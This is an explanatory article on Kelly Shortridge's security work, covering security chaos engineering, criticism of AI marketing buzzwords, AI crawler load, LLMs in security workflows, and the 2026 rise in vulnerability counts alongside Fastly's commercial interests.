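Independent researchers have mostly studied chaos engineering as a whole. In *Chaos Engineering* (2024), Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues reviewed 96 academic and industry sources and concluded that the method can reveal weaknesses that conventional tests often miss. They compiled others' reports and did not test the method themselves. According to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild*, earlier evidence on adoption came from single organisations or from a survey by Gremlin, which sells chaos engineering tools. No independent study appears to have compared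 breaches or recovery times at companies that use security chaos engineering with those at similar companies that don't.

### Cost, risk and rare attacks

Corey Quinn, the host of Screaming in the Cloud, raised the objection about cost with Shortridge. He runs his newsletter's publishing system from a single region of Amazon's cloud. If that region failed for days, he would write the week's issue by hand, so paying for a backup would be a waste. Shortridge agreed that the right level of spending depends on the business, and suggested that many companies could find the money by dropping security tools that don't help them.

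The O'Reilly book's chapter *Building and Delivering* answers "In a word, no" to whether resilience adds complexity and expense, on the grounds that secure software and good software have so much in common. That is too strong, since experiments take staff time. Hochstein (2018), in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix*, reported that people still had to interpret the results. Automation could reduce the work. In *ChaosEater* (2025), large language models chose which faults to introduce, although a company might hesitate to let a model do so on a live system.

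A related complaint is that some experiments are unnecessary. In *Revisiting*, Meiklejohn (2023) objected to switching off a server just to see whether a program can handle a lost connection, when a programmer can simulate the error in code. He is right about such faults, and Shortridge also recommends testing for faults during development. The port experiment was different because its result depended on a firewall, a configuration tool and human responders working together.

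The danger to live systems is more serious, because an experiment meant to prevent an outage could cause one. Hochstein warned that nobody will use a chaos tool unless it is safe, and that the safety features make it more complicated. Shortridge advises teams to start outside the live system and to test first only what they are already confident about. A test copy is safer but may have different settings, so UnitedHealth could have tested a copy with a perfectly configured firewall and learned nothing about the real one.

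Rare attacks are harder to prepare for because engineers can test only what they think of. Shortridge recommends basing experiments on past incidents, which works well for attacks that recur but badly for new ones. Shortridge also argues that the details of an attack matter less than the design of the system. If a billing program can't reach the customer database, an intruder who takes over the program can't use it to steal the database, however unusual the break-in was. This protects against many new attacks, but not one that defeats the isolation itself.

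Serious breaches are rare, which also makes the method's benefits difficult to measure. If 5% of companies had a serious breach each year and security chaos engineering cut that to 2.5%, researchers would need to follow about 900 companies that use it and 900 that don't for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large an effect. A more practical study would measure how quickly teams detect and recover from the same simulated attack, which none of them had seen before. It could randomly assign some of the teams to practise with chaos experiments first.

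## How Shortridge came to comment on AI

Long before they wrote a book on how to test security products, Shortridge was asking for evidence that the products work, and startups that advertised AI were an early target. Shortridge's later comments on AI reflected the jobs they held. At Fastly, they commented first on AI crawlers and then on the use in security work of large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that can write and analyse text and code.

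### "AI" as a buzzword

From 2017, Shortridge made a yearly bingo card of the 25 most common buzzwords on security startups' websites. "ML + AI" (machine learning and artificial intelligence) was on the 2017 and 2018 cards. In *Top 25 Infosec Buzzwords*, which they posted in February 2019 under the username swagitda, it ranked eighth with a count of 36, while "Automated" ranked first with 74.

Shortridge explained the complaint in the 2020 edition, an article for Vice. Shortridge looked at 100 startups that had raised venture capital in the past year. More than half said that machine learning or AI powered their product, "albeit with scant implementation details". Buyers couldn't tell whether this meant a set of if-then rules, a simple statistical formula, or an algorithm that would take a long time to learn what was normal on their systems.

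The difference matters to a buyer. Suppose two products are both advertised as using AI to detect stolen passwords. One flags every login from abroad, including those of employees on business trips. The other learns each employee's habits and may be of little use until it has collected weeks of data.

Shortridge mostly doubted the startups' marketing. Only the remark about slow learning concerns what the technology can do, and it applies to one technique. Shortridge did not claim that machine learning can't detect attacks. They read the startups' websites but did not test the products, so some of the companies may have had good software that their websites described badly. Shortridge also had a commercial interest, because their employer, Capsule8, sold security software.

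They also mocked the industry with a crude text generator. For *The Cyber speaks*, a CyberScoop article of predictions for 2020, Shortridge fed more than 1,000 security predictions into a Markov chain, a program that chooses each word from those that followed the previous word or few words in its source text. One result was "we'll fight AI with AI". They had made a similar list for 2018, which they advertised in December 2017 as full of "AI-powered insights". The joke was that real predictions were so formulaic that scrambled ones sounded almost normal. CyberScoop barely edited the program's output, so the lines about AI are not evidence of Shortridge's opinions.

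In 2023 Shortridge extended the complaint to the whole industry, saying on Screaming in the Cloud that security vendors "kind of thrive on a lack of evidence" because few security teams check whether their tools help during an incident. Shortridge added that a tool can create as much work as it saves, since staff have to adjust it and make sense of its output. The criticism could apply to the LLM products then starting to reach the market, but the interview was not about AI and Shortridge did not make that connection.

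### AI crawlers

Shortridge's first dated comment on LLM companies appears to be in an interview RedMonk published on 17 October 2024. They said Fastly's customers could write their own rules to block "ChatGPT bots if you don't want them scraping your site". Shortridge gave this as an example of how much control customers have, and didn't criticise OpenAI.

The simplest rule of this kind checks the name that a crawler gives when it requests a page. It stops crawlers that give their real names, but one that gives the name of an ordinary browser gets through. Some AI crawlers fetch pages to answer users' questions, so a website that blocks them may lose readers who would have followed a link in the answer.

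On 19 August 2025, Techstrong TV interviewed Shortridge about AI crawlers in *Fastly VP Kelly Shortridge on AI Crawler Infrastructure and Security Challenges* (2025). According to the interview's summary, Shortridge discussed the infrastructure and security problems that crawlers were creating for IT teams. The summary does not include Shortridge's reasons or any figures.

An invented example shows why crawlers can overload a website. A newspaper has 500,000 articles in its archive, but most of its readers want the latest 200. Fastly's servers hold copies of those, so the newspaper's own servers normally handle only one request a second. A crawler requests every article in the archive at ten requests a second. For almost 14 hours, the newspaper's servers handle about 11 times their usual load, although the number of readers hasn't changed.

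Shortridge had already recommended a partial remedy for a similar problem. They told RedMonk that caching, which keeps copies of pages on the edge servers, helps against attackers who flood a website with ordinary-looking requests. The more pages the edge servers can supply, the fewer an attacker can use to overload the site itself. Caching works less well against a crawler that wants each old page once, because the first request for a page still has to go to the newspaper. Crawlers also complicate security, because their heavy traffic can hide an attack and attackers can give their own programs the name of a well-known crawler.

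None of this implies doubt about what AI can do, because a crawler puts the same load on a website whether the model it gathers data for is excellent or useless.

### LLMs in security work

Shortridge discussed the uses of LLMs with the programmer and podcast host Scott Hanselman in an episode released on 23 April 2026. *The Joy of Unplugging Cables* (Hanselman, 2026) lists "where LLMs fit (and don't fit) in security workflows" among its topics. The wording suggests that Shortridge sees both uses and limits, which makes this their clearest known comment on what LLMs can do. ACM ByteCast released the same conversation on 30 June. Neither podcast's summary specifies which tasks Shortridge thought suitable, or why.

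Their ranking of security fixes is one way to sort the tasks, although it is not a record of what they told Hanselman. An LLM that warns staff about suspicious emails would rank low, because somebody still has to notice the warning and act on it. One that helps engineers replace dangerous old code would rank much higher, because it could remove the hazard. In 2023 Shortridge compared programs in C, a language that makes memory errors easy, to the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park*, and said that rewriting such programs is sometimes the only sensible choice. Engineers would still have to test the new code, because an LLM can introduce new mistakes.

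Security chaos engineering could also provide the evidence that Shortridge found missing from vendors' claims. A company that uses an LLM to sort security alerts could deliberately misconfigure a port, as UnitedHealth did, and see whether the model passes the resulting alert to a person or dismisses it as harmless. The company should repeat the test, because an LLM may respond differently to the same alert on another day.

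Shortridge does not appear to have commented publicly on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their silence is not evidence of how large they consider these risks.

### More flaws, and the same share exploited

AI has since changed the problem that Shortridge's security work addresses. According to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article from the French technology site Clubic, the count of new software vulnerabilities for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

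These figures support Shortridge's objection, in the RedMonk interview, to playing "whack-a-mole" with vulnerabilities. Someone who spent five minutes reading about each of 100,000 flaws would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Nearly 99% of that time would go on flaws that no attacker is known to have used.

A company therefore needs a quick way to choose. In *How React2Shell is evolving* (December 2025), Shortridge proposed asking how easily attackers can automate and scale an attack, and how many steps remain between the attack and their goal. React2Shell was alarming on both counts. An attacker needed no password and could take control of a server with a single request, which a program could send to thousands of websites. A company could wait to fix a flaw that only a logged-in administrator can use and that merely crashes a reporting page.

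Attackers' behaviour fitted this assessment. In *Fastly’s Proactive Protection for React2Shell*, Shortridge reported that requests matching the attack rose by 2,775%, to nearly 29 times the starting level, in the 24 hours after working attack code became public. The count covers only traffic that Fastly's firewall inspected and includes scans for vulnerable websites, so it does not measure successful break-ins.

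The share of flaws exploited has held steady at 1.4%, but the number exploited has risen because the total has more than doubled since 2025. That share comes to about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026 so far, or more than four a day. The same share of the 2025 total would have been under 700, or fewer than two a day. The 2026 number may still rise as attackers begin to exploit flaws from recent months.

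A strategy based on recovery is harder to sustain when more flaws are exploited. A company that has six serious incidents a year and spends two weeks recovering from each is in recovery for 12 weeks. With 12 incidents, it would be in recovery for almost half the year unless it recovered faster. Not every company's incidents will necessarily double, since the number depends on which software a company runs and how well it has isolated its systems. But resilience has to include reducing the number of incidents as well as recovering from them.

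Another difficulty is that being able to release security patches quickly helps only once a patch exists. Shortridge told RedMonk that a company able to release software changes on demand can do the same with security patches. PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws that Shortridge wrote about in 2026, became public in October. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes an estimate that PHP underpins 70% of websites. Amazon traced one attempted attack to 17 October, but PHP's developers did not release their fixes until 21 October, so for those four days even the fastest engineering team had no official patch to install. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes the worldwide rush to install the fixes.

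Isolation, which Shortridge has long recommended, is more useful in such a gap because it doesn't depend on a patch. An intruder who exploited PHP2Shell could do only what the website's PHP program had permission to do, although that could include stealing any customer records the program needed for its normal work. Isolation also depends on software, and AI may find flaws in that software too.

AI could also weaken one of Shortridge's arguments about how attackers behave. During the React2Shell attacks, relatively few requests used tricks to get past firewalls, and Shortridge suggested that attackers were saving these tricks for valuable targets, because using them widely would reveal them to defenders. If AI makes new tricks easy to find, attackers have less reason to save them. A flaw that looked too difficult to exploit at scale when a team first assessed it might also become easy to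 exploit a month later, so teams would have to ask Shortridge's two questions again. The stable share of flaws that are exploited suggests that AI has so far done more to uncover flaws than to make each one more likely to be exploited.

### What Fastly sells

Fastly can make money from all of these problems. Its website offers to protect customers from "AI-scale threats", keep bots away from their content and help them "scale AI systems". New flaws also give Fastly a chance to sell its products. Three months before PHP2Shell, Fastly's *Added virtual patch for CVE-2026-63030 (wp2shell, also covers CVE-2026-60137)* (2026) announced protection against flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. As Chief Product Officer, Shortridge is responsible for products that their warnings about crawlers and urgent flaws could help sell.

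That is a reason to check the warnings, and some of them hold up well. Shortridge told readers that Fastly's React2Shell protection was no substitute for updating their software, which is sound advice whether or not a reader is a Fastly customer. Shortridge also told RedMonk that there was "no silver bullet" and that a web firewall was not enough by itself.

Shortridge has been less strict about evidence for Fastly's own products. They told RedMonk that the company's firewall had a "very, very, very low false positive rate", meaning it rarely blocks legitimate visitors, but gave no number. The React2Shell articles include figures for attempted attacks but not for the share that the virtual patch stopped. Fastly could supply the missing evidence by sending known attacks and ordinary requests to a protected test website, then publishing how many of each the firewall blocked.
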